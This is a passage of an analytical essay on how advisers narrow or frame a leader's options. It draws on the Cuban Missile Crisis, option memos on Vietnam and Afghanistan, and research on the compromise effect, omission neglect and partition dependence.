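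Allison had also blamed a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force for much of the ten-day delay before the U-2 flight that found the missiles. The new edition says that senior officials argued about the flight until Kennedy approved it on 9 October, and that bad weather then delayed it. Bernstein contends in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the revision still fails to explain the crisis.

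### How the blockade gained ground

Allison's Model III account focuses on who supported the blockade. McNamara first argued that missiles in Cuba made little difference to American security. When he saw that Kennedy wanted a strong response, he supported the blockade as the next best option. The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, compared a surprise air strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

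On Wednesday 17 October Kennedy kept a campaign engagement in Connecticut to avoid making the Soviet government suspicious. By the time he returned, McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the president's counsel, Theodore Sorensen, had come to support the blockade. Sorensen gave him a four-page memo on where the advisers agreed and disagreed. Its strongest argument was that no air strike could be limited to the missiles. Sorensen was repeating what the Air Force had said, so nothing suggests that he slanted the memo. But Kennedy received the Air Force planners' estimate from a man who opposed the strike, and Allison reports that nobody on either side tested the estimate that week.

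In this account, Kennedy tentatively chose the blockade the next evening. He later said he had kept the quick strike in mind until Sunday, which suggests that the alliance of advisers did not settle the matter.

Bendor and Hammond doubt that bargaining explains the choice of the blockade. Allison's own evidence indicates that Kennedy and his closest associates preferred it to the other options, and nobody seems to have traded anything for it. Bendor and Hammond also point out that people with the same goal can argue fiercely about how to reach it. If the advisers all wanted the missiles gone and disagreed only about what would work, they had reason to persuade one another but no need to bargain.

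The advisers' posts were also a poor guide to their opinions. Krasner notes that the defence secretary was among the least warlike of them, while Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who wanted an air strike, held no office that would explain his view. The Joint Chiefs' opinions were closer to what their posts would predict.

An advisor's post may affect his information more than his preferences. Schub argues in *Informing the Leader* that leaders short of time rely on the heads of different bureaucracies to gather information. Some report mainly on an adversary's military strength, and others on its political character, which is harder to assess. The first group can therefore sound more certain. In 1962 a general could put a percentage on the destruction of missiles, which a diplomat could not do for a Soviet move against Berlin.

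### Habit or design

Writers often cite the missile crisis as evidence both that organizational routines unintentionally shorten a leader's list of options and that officials shorten it on purpose to get the decision they want. Allison's 1971 book did not separate these claims. In a passage that Bendor and Hammond quote, he wrote that a short list reflects the effort of working out alternatives, but also each organization's interest in "controlling, rather than presenting, choices", for example by listing one real option alongside two extreme ones.

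Some of Kennedy's advisers suspected the military of deliberately manipulating his options. Acheson complained that the military kept obscuring a narrow proposal with "trimmings", and others thought the Air Force was withholding the option of a limited strike to force Kennedy into an invasion. The chiefs had a motive, since they saw the crisis as an opportunity to remove Castro.

The evidence fits habit better than design. The Air Force firmly believed in destroying air defences before sending pilots against other targets, and it would have applied that rule wherever it was planning an attack. When Taylor saw another increase in sorties at a Pentagon meeting, he told his colleagues that they were defeating themselves with their "own cleverness". He had no obvious reason to pretend to them. The increases also made the strike less attractive to Kennedy, but this is weak evidence against design,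 because a manoeuvre can backfire, as the Soleimani slide may have done. Habit and design can also work together, because officers who want a large operation have little reason to question cautious assumptions that call for one.

A leader needs to know whether her planners are following habit or steering her, because the remedies differ. If they are following habit, she can tell them to drop an assumption, such as the one about air defences, and they may produce the smaller plan. If they are steering her, the same order may only produce another discouraging estimate, so she needs someone else to check it.

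In both cases, Kennedy knew which option was missing and kept asking about it, unlike a mayor who never learns that she could build a new bridge. But he lacked a worked-out plan for a limited strike and an independent judgement of whether it would succeed.

### Could Kennedy have overruled them?

Krasner's main objection is that Allison makes presidents look weaker than they are and so excuses them from responsibility. A president appoints department heads, decides whose advice he hears and can demand more alternatives. Robert Kennedy's post did not entitle him to join the discussions, but his brother wanted him there.

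Krasner also doubts that a more favourable estimate would have changed the choice. Robert Kennedy would still have objected to a surprise attack, and a blockade left the air strike available for later. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the president had reason to distrust confident military forecasts. No one could be sure that the photographs showed every missile. Reconnaissance planes made 20 high-altitude flights before President Kennedy announced the blockade and 85 low-level flights afterwards, which suggests to Krasner that the intelligence agencies also were not sure.

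These are good reasons to think that the estimate was not decisive, but they do not show that Kennedy could have had a reliable limited strike just by asking. On 21 October he questioned Sweeney in person and got the same answer. The right to demand alternatives is less useful when only one organization can say whether they would work. Aghion and Tirole describe this gap between formal and real authority. Krasner himself accepts that a president may have to choose from his officials' options when time is short.

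He also finds Allison more convincing on how organizations carry out a decision. Kennedy wanted to understand the blockade step by step, but he learned only on the morning it began that the Navy might drop small depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. The submarine was carrying a nuclear-armed torpedo. When Kennedy chose the "blockade" option, he was also choosing steps he had not yet heard about.

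### How rigid are organizations?

McNamara had ordered the depth-charge procedure only the day before, so it was not an old routine. David Welch, whom *Informing the Leader* lists among the critics of Model III, argued in 1992 that the evidence for organizational rigidity is weak, and much of the 1999 edition's detail supports him. Tactical Air Command built a copy of the concrete aircraft shelters in Cuba so its pilots could practise bombing them. Sweeney placed himself under an admiral's command to prepare the strike, an unusual arrangement between two services. Planners revised the target list after each round of photographs.

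Some military routines ran unchanged in places that senior officials were not watching, while the air plan, which Kennedy asked about repeatedly, kept changing. The Strategic Air Command followed its standard alert plan and sent nuclear-armed bombers to civilian airports, some of which were within range of the missiles in Cuba. On 26 October, a California base that had just put nuclear warheads on some of its missiles launched an unarmed one over the Pacific because a test was scheduled.

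Bendor and Hammond also criticize the reasoning behind Model II, in which Allison infers that organizations' behaviour will be simple and predictable because they follow simple rules. Chess has six kinds of piece and a few rules for moving them, but no player will ever exhaust the possible games. An armed force can likewise combine familiar routines into an operation it has never tried.

They add that routines make options possible. An air force with a manual looks clumsy next to a perfectly rational planner who has unlimited time, but it looks capable next to the same officers without the manual. The blockade took some 180 ships, so Kennedy could hardly have had it as an option without existing routines.

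Organizations can also be more reliable than any of their parts. If each of three teams working independently has a 50 per cent chance of designing a workable plan, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Kennedy's figures for the air strike came mostly from one command using one method, and the civilian review came a week later.

Their broadest complaint is that Allison's predictions do not follow from his models. Model III predicts that officials' posts shape their opinions, but it also allows for the influence of personality, friendship and past commitments. McNamara's caution therefore cannot refute the model, and the chiefs' enthusiasm for force does little to confirm it. Allison's cases cannot test the models properly, but they can still suggest where to look for influence over a list of options.

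### From one crisis to ordinary decisions

Allison picked the missile crisis because it seemed to suit Model I best. Kennedy gave it almost all his time and bypassed the usual channels. If routines shaped his options even then, they should matter more in a road-repair decision that no senior official examines closely.

The inference is reasonable about attention, but a crisis also leaves little time, which makes leaders more dependent on existing plans. A minister who dislikes her options for road repairs can give the planners three months to develop others. In Kennedy's case, another week and the end of secrecy were enough to make a smaller air strike look feasible. Allison and Zelikow think that a president today would expect a leak within 48 hours and feel forced to decide sooner. On that timetable, Kennedy would have had to choose while he and most of his advisers still leaned towards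 bombing.

A single crisis cannot show how often routines remove an option that a leader would have chosen. Scholars picked this one for its importance, and they know far more about it than about most decisions. Even so, Allison's first account, which drew on many interviews with participants, was wrong about the air plan and probably about the blockade line, and scholars needed secret recordings and declassified files to correct it. Most meetings leave only minutes and memories, so confident accounts of who narrowed the options in them, and why, deserve more doubt than Allison's did.

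## The three-option memo with a favoured middle

In a three-option memo of this kind, the writers place the course they prefer between two that hardly anyone would choose. People in Washington call this the Goldilocks option, or "Option B" or "Option C", depending on the favoured course's letter. Allison suspected in 1971 that organizations sometimes list one real option alongside two extreme ones.

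The three-option memo is associated with Henry Kissinger, who complained in his memoirs that cabinet departments used it. In an extract published as Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, he wrote that a department that has to offer options will typically put its preferred one between "two absurd alternatives as straw men". A totally ignorant president, he said, could satisfy every department by always choosing the second of three options. He thought departments were built to develop one policy rather than a range of choices.

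### Two ways for the middle to win

Suppose a mayor can repair a bridge for $20 million or replace it for $60 million, and her engineer wants to replace it. He could send her a memo with three options: close the bridge, replace it, or build a $300 million landmark. She picks replacement because the other two are absurd. The memo works because it leaves out repair, and it fails if she thinks of repair herself. The absurd options only make the omission harder to notice. If the engineer had listed replacement alone, she would probably have asked what else she could do.

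He could also list repair, replacement and the landmark. This list omits no sensible option. If she would have chosen repair from a list of two but chooses replacement from this list of three, the landmark has changed her decision even though she rejected it. Psychologists call this the compromise effect, the tendency to choose an option more often when it lies between two extremes. If she had a fixed ranking of the options, adding the landmark could only make her choose the landmark or leave her with repair.

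Kissinger's straw men suggest that the memo steers the president by omitting serious alternatives. If both extremes are absurd, a perfectly consistent president needs no psychological bias to choose the middle option. The compromise effect occurs only when the reader takes the extremes seriously enough to weigh them, and experiments have tested only this effect.

### Cameras, beers and policies

In experiments reported in 1989, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson found that products tended to gain buyers when an added option made them the middle choice, a pattern known as the compromise effect. He argued that people who are unsure what they want look for the choice they can best defend, and a middle option is easy to defend. The effect tended to be stronger among participants who expected to justify their decision to others, as mayors and presidents nearly always must.

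Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky published a clear example in 1992. People choosing between a camera for about $170 and a better one for $240 split evenly. When a second group could also choose a $470 model, 57 per cent took the middle camera, 22 per cent the cheapest and 21 per cent the most expensive. If the new model had only drawn buyers away from the other two, the middle camera's share could not have risen above 50 per cent. The increase was only 7 points, however, so an advisor could use an effect of this size to sway a leader who was nearly undecided, but would gain little from it otherwise.

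Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had found a related effect in 1982 by adding a decoy. Suppose the mayor is choosing between a $20 million ferry that carries 5,000 vehicles a day and a $60 million bridge that carries 20,000. The engineer adds a second bridge that costs $70 million and carries 18,000. It is worse than the first bridge in both respects, so the mayor has no reason to choose it, but it still carries more than the ferry. In experiments with products such as cars and beers, a decoy like this made people more likely to choose the option that beat it. In 1997, Kaisa Herne tested both effects on hypothetical policies and found that an added option could shift people's choices there too.

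Decoys have worked poorly in more realistic tests. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the decoy effect largely vanished when people judged options from pictures or experience instead of numbers. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse and do not already have a strong preference.

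Many leaders have strong preferences about war or taxes, which makes the trick less likely to work on them. But a memo that compares costs and troop numbers in a table resembles the original experiments more than a shelf of real drinks does. The failed tests concern decoys, so they do not refute the compromise effect, but they make it risky to assume that a finding about cameras holds for a president choosing how to fight a war.

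### Options A, B and C for Vietnam

On the eve of the 1964 election, President Lyndon Johnson asked a group of officials to re-examine American policy in Vietnam. William Bundy of the State Department and John McNaughton of the Defense Department drafted the group's options paper, according to the State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, trace the three options through November in *Military Pressures Against NVN*.

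| Option | Early version | Version at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| A | carry on, with reprisals for attacks on US forces | the same, plus low-level pressure on North Vietnam |
| B | sustained attacks on the North, with talks only while the bombing continued | faster and less flexible attacks, with talks in effect dropped |
| C | modest attacks to bring the North to talks, suspended if talks began | stronger attacks and tougher terms, much like the early B |

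By the end, every option included military pressure on the North, and every option set terms for talks that the North would not accept.

Officials had considered a wider range in October. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists four options from George Ball, the under secretary of state, including working for a political settlement. Bundy had then listed five, including tolerating negotiations among the Vietnamese and having the United States start negotiations itself.

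At a meeting on 19 November, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Johnson that the planners had focused on a settlement on any terms obtainable, a sharp increase in military pressure, and an "in between" course. This list put a moderate option between two extremes. Johnson asked to hear the alternatives again, and Bundy read out A, B and C, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* (1964). Option A was now to continue the present policy, which was visibly not working, instead of seeking a settlement.

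Bundy's brother McGeorge, the national security adviser, then warned Johnson that the planners were moving towards C and would keep going unless he objected. He added that nobody had made progress on a persuasive case for negotiating and withdrawing. Rusk and William Bundy answered that Ball had made some, though others said he had been busy with other work. In the memorandum, Johnson asks for the military to take part before any firm decision. He does not ask for the case for withdrawal, even though McGeorge had told him it was lacking, so ignorance of the gap cannot explain his choice.

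Johnson's advisers finally recommended an extended version of A together with the first measures of C. On 1 December he approved the first phase and agreed in principle to a second phase of gradually escalating air strikes. The Pentagon Papers conclude that the advisers left him no real choice because they had merged the alternatives into a compromise before he saw them. But they add that the White House was probably giving the group some guidance, in which case Johnson helped to narrow his own options.

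There is little sign that anyone planned the result. The representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected so forcefully to two fallback positions (a compromise and a rationale for withdrawal) that the group downgraded them. This open bargaining among officials narrowed the list as effectively as a plot would have. Reviewers quoted in the CIA's *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* (1964) called the drafts "careful and sophisticated" and found their intelligence judgements free of wishful thinking. Their assessment is evidence against crude slanting, but it is less informative about the missing option, because the reviewers also agreed that the United States had to do something new to prevent South Vietnam's collapse.

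In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), Gelb and Betts describe the same habit throughout the war, with papers "loaded with false options": humiliating defeat, total war and Option B (quoted in The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks*, 2013). Option B, the middle course, placated hawks and doves inside the government. Gelb and Betts also argue that the decision-making system worked, because it sustained a commitment that six administrations believed in. On this view, the false options expressed a conviction the presidents shared, so nobody needed to trick them into it.

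The National Interest describes a different danger, that of leaders making large choices without noticing. Each middle option looks moderate next to the listed alternatives, but it becomes the starting point for the next memo. If every middle option enlarges a force by half, five in a row make it more than seven times as large.

### Afghanistan in 2009

President Barack Obama's advisers used the device knowingly. Early in 2009 Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, reviewed policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan for Obama. The journalist Bob Woodward describes in *Obama's Wars* the meeting on 17 March at which senior officials chose among Riedel's military options. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, remarked that Riedel had followed "the classic Henry Kissinger model", with two ridiculous options and one in the middle. "Guilty as charged," Riedel replied. Everyone recognised the device, and all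 but Vice President Joe Biden backed Riedel's strategy, which included the option of sending 4,000 trainers.

Recognising the tactic therefore did not stop the memo from working, perhaps because most of the officials wanted the middle option anyway. A reader can also know that two options are fake without knowing what a fourth would be.

Both extremes had more merit than Gates implied. One was to send another 100,000 troops, a figure based on the standard ratio in counterinsurgency theory. Riedel's report recommended a "fully resourced" counterinsurgency, which this option fitted, though nobody took it seriously. Douglas Lute, a general on the National Security Council staff, saw that the troop numbers did not add up. The other extreme seems to have been close to Biden's view, which Woodward says Gates had called ridiculous. Biden favoured a narrower campaign against terrorists and asked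 the meeting to note his dissent. Riedel passed it on when he briefed Obama the next day.

By the autumn, the American commander in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal, wanted 40,000 more troops. He presented this as the middle option, between 10,000–11,000 troops, mostly to train Afghan forces, and 85,000 for a more robust counterinsurgency.

Obama had been asking for choices that would limit American involvement and provide a way out. He later told aides that military leaders had been "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted", according to the extract from Woodward's book in Outside the Beltway's *Woodward*. *Obligatory Bob Woodward Post* (Logan, 2010) discusses an episode from the book that supports his complaint. Some officers had developed a "hybrid option" of 20,000 troops, but Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did not want it taken to Obama.

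But the generals were not alone in leaving out withdrawal. At a meeting of about 18 people on 30 September, Obama asked whether anybody thought the United States should leave Afghanistan. As the journalist John R. MacArthur recounts from Woodward's book, nobody spoke, and Obama moved on. They may all have thought it should stay, or nobody may have wanted to be the first to say yes in front of the others.

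Sapolsky (2010) notes in *Obama's War* that Obama decided to send 30,000 troops and to begin withdrawals in July 2011. This is weak evidence for the compromise effect. He chose three-quarters of the middle option's troops, a figure much closer to the midpoint of the two smaller options (about 25,000) than to the midpoint of the two larger ones (about 62,000). He also changed the plan's length by setting a withdrawal date. The 85,000 option may still have made 30,000 feel restrained, but nobody knows what he would have chosen without it.

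Another explanation is political. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, thought that "No Democratic president can go against military advice, especially if he asked for it". Small Wars Journal's *Book review* (2010) treats this remark as the theme of Woodward's book. Polls make Panetta's view plausible. *Bargaining with the Military* (Payne, 2023) reports that during the Iraq War an average of 76 per cent of Americans expressed high confidence in the military, compared with 40 per cent for the presidency. If Panetta was right, the generals would have got most of what they wanted from Obama however they arranged the memo.

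### When the middle does not hold

A leader who suspects padding may cut every request, and the people who write the requests will notice. Rosa Brooks, an Obama appointee at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2011, discusses this mistrust in *Obama vs. the Generals* (Politico, 2013). A former White House official told her that planners who need 50,000 troops, and know the White House will halve the figure, will ask for 100,000. If the White House then learns about the doubling, it has a reason to cut requests by more than half. After a few rounds, nobody can tell from the request how many troops the mission needs. The National Interest considers this worse than an ordinary Option C, because a president who knows that the department wants the middle option can allow for it.

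The suspicion may also be mistaken. Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes (2016), in *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, point out that officers learn to err on the side of caution when they estimate how many troops a task requires. In 1992, for instance, military estimates put the force needed to intervene in Bosnia at 400,000 troops. Civilians can mistake such figures for manipulation. After months of argument over the Afghan total, the Pentagon asked for another 4,500 support troops. Obama said he was done, and Gates later wrote that he came closer to resigning that day than on any other.

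Sometimes the leader picks an extreme option, as Trump did with Soleimani after the attacks on the embassy in Baghdad. An option that looks absurd in a briefing can look reasonable after the next attack, and by then the leader knows that his officers consider it feasible. Davidson and colleagues found that officers similarly fear that a hypothetical option mentioned by one adviser will commit the Pentagon to a risky operation. This fear discourages officers from bluffing, but also from mentioning unusual options that a president might want to hear.

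Leaders can ignore the list. According to Collins (2020), in *Preparing Senior Officers and Their Counterparts for Interagency National Security Decisionmaking*, President George W. Bush sought advice outside the chain of command and overruled his military advisers when he decided in 2007 to send more troops to Iraq. Leaders also arrange lists themselves. Payne found that both Bush and Obama manipulated the process during the Iraq War so that the military would recommend what the president already wanted. A memo with the president's favourite option in the middle may therefore have come from an adviser steering him or from one told what to write.

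### A favoured middle that nobody planned

Military planners can produce the same kind of memo without trying to steer anyone. Under American doctrine, a regional command should deliver several courses of action. A full plan includes detailed calculations of troop movements and supplies, and civilians may wait weeks for a single workable one. Davidson and colleagues report that planners often have time to work out only their preferred course thoroughly, and that they add "high" and "low" variants that are less suitable and less detailed. The president then sees one solid plan between two weaker ones, as he would if the planners were using Kissinger's trick.

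Military training also encourages the habit. General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in an interview quoted by Collins that officers learn to draw up high-risk, medium-risk and low-risk courses, and then "we pick the middle risk option and execute." An officer who has done this for thirty years may still put his preferred option in the middle when he advises a president.

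This explanation differs from Allison's point about routines, because here the routine shapes the list of options as well as the available actions. Davidson (2013), in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*, had already argued that the planning process expects a kind of guidance that presidents do not give. Planners want a clear objective before they work out how to reach it, but a president wants to know what each objective would require before he commits to one. If the planners have to guess the objective, their options will tend to pursue the same one with different amounts of force, and a president who wants a different objective will not find it on the list.

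Officers can do better if they have time. In 2013 Dempsey sent the Senate a short public letter with five military options for Syria, each with its own end state, costs and risks. The letter drew on two years of planning.

Officers had already developed the 20,000-troop option, so lack of time cannot explain why Mullen wanted to keep it from Obama. He may still have had an honest reason. Collins writes that planners ask whether a course of action would do the job, whether the forces can carry it out, and whether the public and allies would accept it. Collins adds that the Pentagon can be reluctant to offer options that fail these tests. Officers are well placed to judge the first two, but the third is largely a political question. An officer who drops an option because the public would not accept it has made part of the president's decision for him.

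## Missing options and the way options are grouped

Kennedy and Obama suspected that options were missing, but a leader who never notices is easier for an advisor to influence. Psychologists have studied how well people notice such gaps, though mostly with lists of causes, risks and product features rather than policies.

### A car that will not start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Their tree covered the reasons a car might not start. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), one group of students saw six branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch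 they saw.

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Three branches missing (29 people) | Other three missing (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other" if people had allowed for the gap | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

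People who could see the branches missing from the first shortened tree gave them 39 points. People who could not see them added only about 6 of those points to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the branches still on the page. For the other shortened tree, the missing branches were worth 53 points, and people who could not see them added about 15 to "all other problems". Everyone's instructions said that the branches "probably don't cover all possibilities", so a line at the end of a memo saying that other options may exist is unlikely to help much.

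A second study replicated the result and found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. An engineer who would rather repair a bridge than replace it could make replacement seem riskier by listing six things that might go wrong with a new bridge and three that might go wrong with repairs.

The researchers also tested professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6 points to "all other problems". Those who saw the first shortened tree gave it 21.5, when they should have given it 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for the students who saw the same tree. But there were only 13 mechanics in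 one group and 16 in the other, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

The diagram clearly changed people's estimates, but the experiment had no data on why cars actually fail to start, so we can't tell which group was closer to the truth. The people who saw the full tree may have given some branches too much weight just because they were listed.

### Why people forget the missing branches

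Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the habit of judging something likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Seeing a branch on the page makes examples of it easier to think of. In 1988 Hirt and Castellan offered a less worrying explanation. Someone who thinks of a faulty spark plug but finds no ignition branch may remember the fault and count it under "other engine problems" instead of "all other problems", where it was expected. Readers might also trust the tree, assuming that whoever drew it listed the common causes.

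In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all of these explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and they looked separately at how people came up with causes and how they sorted them. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguous categories added to it. People had clear ideas about what a credible tree should contain, but credibility explained none of the error.

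A suspicious leader may therefore do little better than a trusting one, because distrusting an advisor does not help the leader think of a cause the advisor left out. But this generalizes a lot from an experiment about cars. A cover story is a weak substitute for years of working with an advisor, so trust may matter more in a real office.

### Omission neglect

Frank Kardes, David Sanbonmatsu and their colleagues study the wider habit of failing to notice, or allow enough for, missing information or options, which they call omission neglect. Suppose a mayor reads in a memo that a contractor is cheap and quick, but the memo omits his safety record. She ought to hold a milder and less confident opinion of him than if she had read a full report. But in experiments with products, people who judge one item at a time often form opinions just as strong and confident when important facts are missing.

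People are more likely to notice that information is missing when they know the subject. Someone who has built bridges, for example, knows that a memo about one should mention maintenance. People also notice more omissions if they think about their criteria before reading the description. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people are more likely to detect omissions unprompted when they are thinking concretely, and when they are judging something in the near future rather than the distant future. If this holds for policy, a mayor would be more likely to notice gaps in next month's repair plan than in a transport strategy for the next twenty years.

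Comparing options also helps a reader notice missing facts. If a memo gives one contractor's safety record and not the other's, the mayor can see the gap. A table makes this easier because a missing fact leaves an empty cell. But a missing option has no row, so the table looks complete. Most experiments on omission neglect concern missing facts about a product, so they may understate how hard it is to notice a missing option.

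Noticing a gap does not always solve the problem. *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026) explains that consumers who detect an omission often fill it with a guess, which then feels like knowledge and makes them more confident. The mayor might notice that the safety record is missing, assume from the contractor's good reputation that it is fine, and stop worrying.

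Game theory implies she should be much warier. Suppose contractors have good, fair or poor safety records, and each can either publish his record or keep quiet. A contractor with a good record publishes it. Anyone who keeps quiet must then have a fair or poor record, so a contractor with a fair record publishes too, to avoid suspicion that his is poor. Only contractors with poor records gain nothing by publishing, so a careful reader should treat silence as a bad sign.

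People do not reliably reason this way. According to Harvard Business Review's *Missing product information doesn't bother consumers as much as it should*, people in a series of experiments were much too forgiving of sellers who deliberately withheld information. Even those who noticed the omission did not necessarily suspect the seller of hiding something unless the experimenters strongly flagged it.

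The reasoning also works only if the reader knows what the other side could have disclosed. The mayor knows that every contractor has a safety record, so she can ask why she hasn't seen one. But she has no reason to ask about a ferry that no one in the meeting has thought of.

### How many options leaders consider

Decision-makers often consider only one plan, so an advisor has no long list of options to shorten. In a 1993 study, the management researcher Paul Nutt found that managers considered more than one alternative in fewer than a third of the organizational decisions he examined. In the rest, they decided whether to adopt a single plan. About half of these yes-or-no decisions failed in the long run, compared with about a third of the decisions with at least two alternatives.

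This doesn't prove that a longer list leads to a better decision, because managers who look for several alternatives may also be more careful in other ways or have more time and money. But Nutt's figures suggest that take-it-or-leave-it offers are common. Many managers seem to accept a single option without any rule requiring it, whereas a superintendent needed a legal monopoly on proposals to limit Oregon's voters to one budget.

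In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015), Johannes Siebert and Ralph Keeney found that people listing their alternatives left out many good ones, and that they found more and better ones when prompted with their objectives. Advisors presumably have the same weakness. If the engineer's memo leaves out replacement, he may be hiding it, or he may have thought of repair first and stopped looking. The mayor loses the option either way, but questioning him would reveal it only if he had thought of it.

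### Dividing the same options differently

An advisor can also influence a decision without leaving out any options, by changing how they are grouped. Suppose an employee divides her pension savings equally among three funds. If the funds are domestic shares, foreign shares and bonds, she puts two-thirds of her money into shares. If they are shares, domestic bonds and foreign bonds, she puts one-third into shares. Both menus cover the same investments, and she may think she has been cautious in either case.

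People's judgements and allocations tend to change with how possibilities are divided into categories, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, produced it by changing only the wording of a question. Some people estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week. This wording suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so a person who knows nothing about the weather might answer 50 per cent. Others estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. This wording suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and an answer of about 14 per cent.

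Across three questions of this type, 49 per cent of answers matched the equal share when the wording suggested many possibilities, compared with 19 per cent when it suggested two. To test whether suggesting many possibilities simply lowers people's estimates, Fox and Rottenstreich asked whether the warmest day would fall on a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so an equal division among days gives 71 per cent, while a yes-or-no wording suggests 50 per cent. The average answer was 61 per cent with the yes-or-no wording and 72 per cent with the wording that suggested seven days, so suggesting more possibilities did not simply lower estimates.

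### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people begin by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model the result as a mixture of two parts. In its simplest form, it is:

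judged share = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × b

Here n is the number of categories, and b is the share the person would give a category based only on what she knows. The weight λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures the pull towards equal shares. At 0 the grouping has no effect, and at 1 she gives every category an equal share regardless of what she knows.

Fox and Clemen developed the idea for probabilities, but it also helps to explain budgets. Suppose the mayor has $60 million to spend on roads, schools and parks. On her own judgement she would give them 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and λ is 0.4. With three lines in the budget, parks get 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 0.2, or about 25 per cent. The parks director then gets the parks line split into playgrounds and gardens. An equal split would now give each of the four lines a quarter, so parks as a whole get 0.4 × 2/4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32 per cent.

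| Lines in the budget | Roads ($ million) | Schools ($ million) | Parks ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's own judgement | 30.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| Roads, schools, parks | 26.0 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Parks in two lines | 24.0 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| Parks in three lines | 22.8 | 15.6 | 21.6 |

The parks director gains $4 million from one extra line, which puts parks ahead of schools even though the mayor's opinion of parks has not changed. He could get the same $19.2 million by persuading her to merge roads and schools into a single line, because parks would then be one of two lines. The gain depends heavily on λ. If λ were 0.1, the extra line would bring him only $1 million. He would also gain less from splitting a line if the budget had more lines. With ten lines at the start and λ at 0.4, he would gain about $2 million.

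The formula leaves out anything the mayor might learn from a new line. She might reasonably take it as a sign that officials consider playgrounds important. Equal shares can also be a sensible way to hedge or to treat people fairly, but a mayor who wants to be fair still has to decide whether to give equal shares to departments or to lines.

Equal shares cannot fully explain the fault-tree results. The full tree has seven categories. Four of them, "all other problems" and the three branches that a shortened tree omits, have a combined equal share of 57 per cent. In a shortened tree, "all other problems" covers all of these but is only one of four categories, so its equal share is 25 per cent. By the formula, the estimate can fall by at most 32 points, and only if people ignore everything they know about cars. The students' estimates fell by 33 and 38 points, although the students plainly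 had views about cars, so they must also have forgotten some causes or counted them under other branches.

Conversely, Fox and Clemen found that the older explanations, which were availability, ambiguous categories and people's guesses about what the experimenter wants, could not fully account for the partition dependence in their studies. The two lines of research overlap, but both explanations are still needed.

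### Splitting a risk into parts

Many option memos ask the leader to judge how likely a plan is to succeed, and the advisor must again decide how finely to divide the possibilities. In the 1978 experiments, people gave a branch of the fault tree more importance when it appeared as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later generalized this finding in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so a possibility seems more likely when its parts are spelled out and less likely when the parts of its alternative are.

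In the theory, a person's probability for a claim is the support she sees for it, divided by the total support she sees for the claim and its alternative. Suppose the mayor sees 4 units of support for "the new bridge will run late" and 6 for "it will not". She puts the chance of delay at 40 per cent. The engineer then asks about delay from strikes, bad ground or late deliveries of steel, all causes she already knew about. If she sees 2 units of support for each, the support for delay rises to 6 and she puts its chance at 50 per cent.

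An opponent of the bridge can also ask the mayor to estimate the chance of each step separately. If ten independent steps must all succeed, and she gives each at most a 95 per cent chance, the project's chance of success is at most about 60 per cent. A supporter could ask her for a single estimate for the whole project and would probably get a higher figure.

The longer list of risks may be more honest, because people often overlook ways a project can go wrong. Splitting a risk into parts is therefore not evidence of bad faith. The engineer has to divide the possibilities somehow, and no division is neutral for every reader.

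### Companies, clinics and hiring

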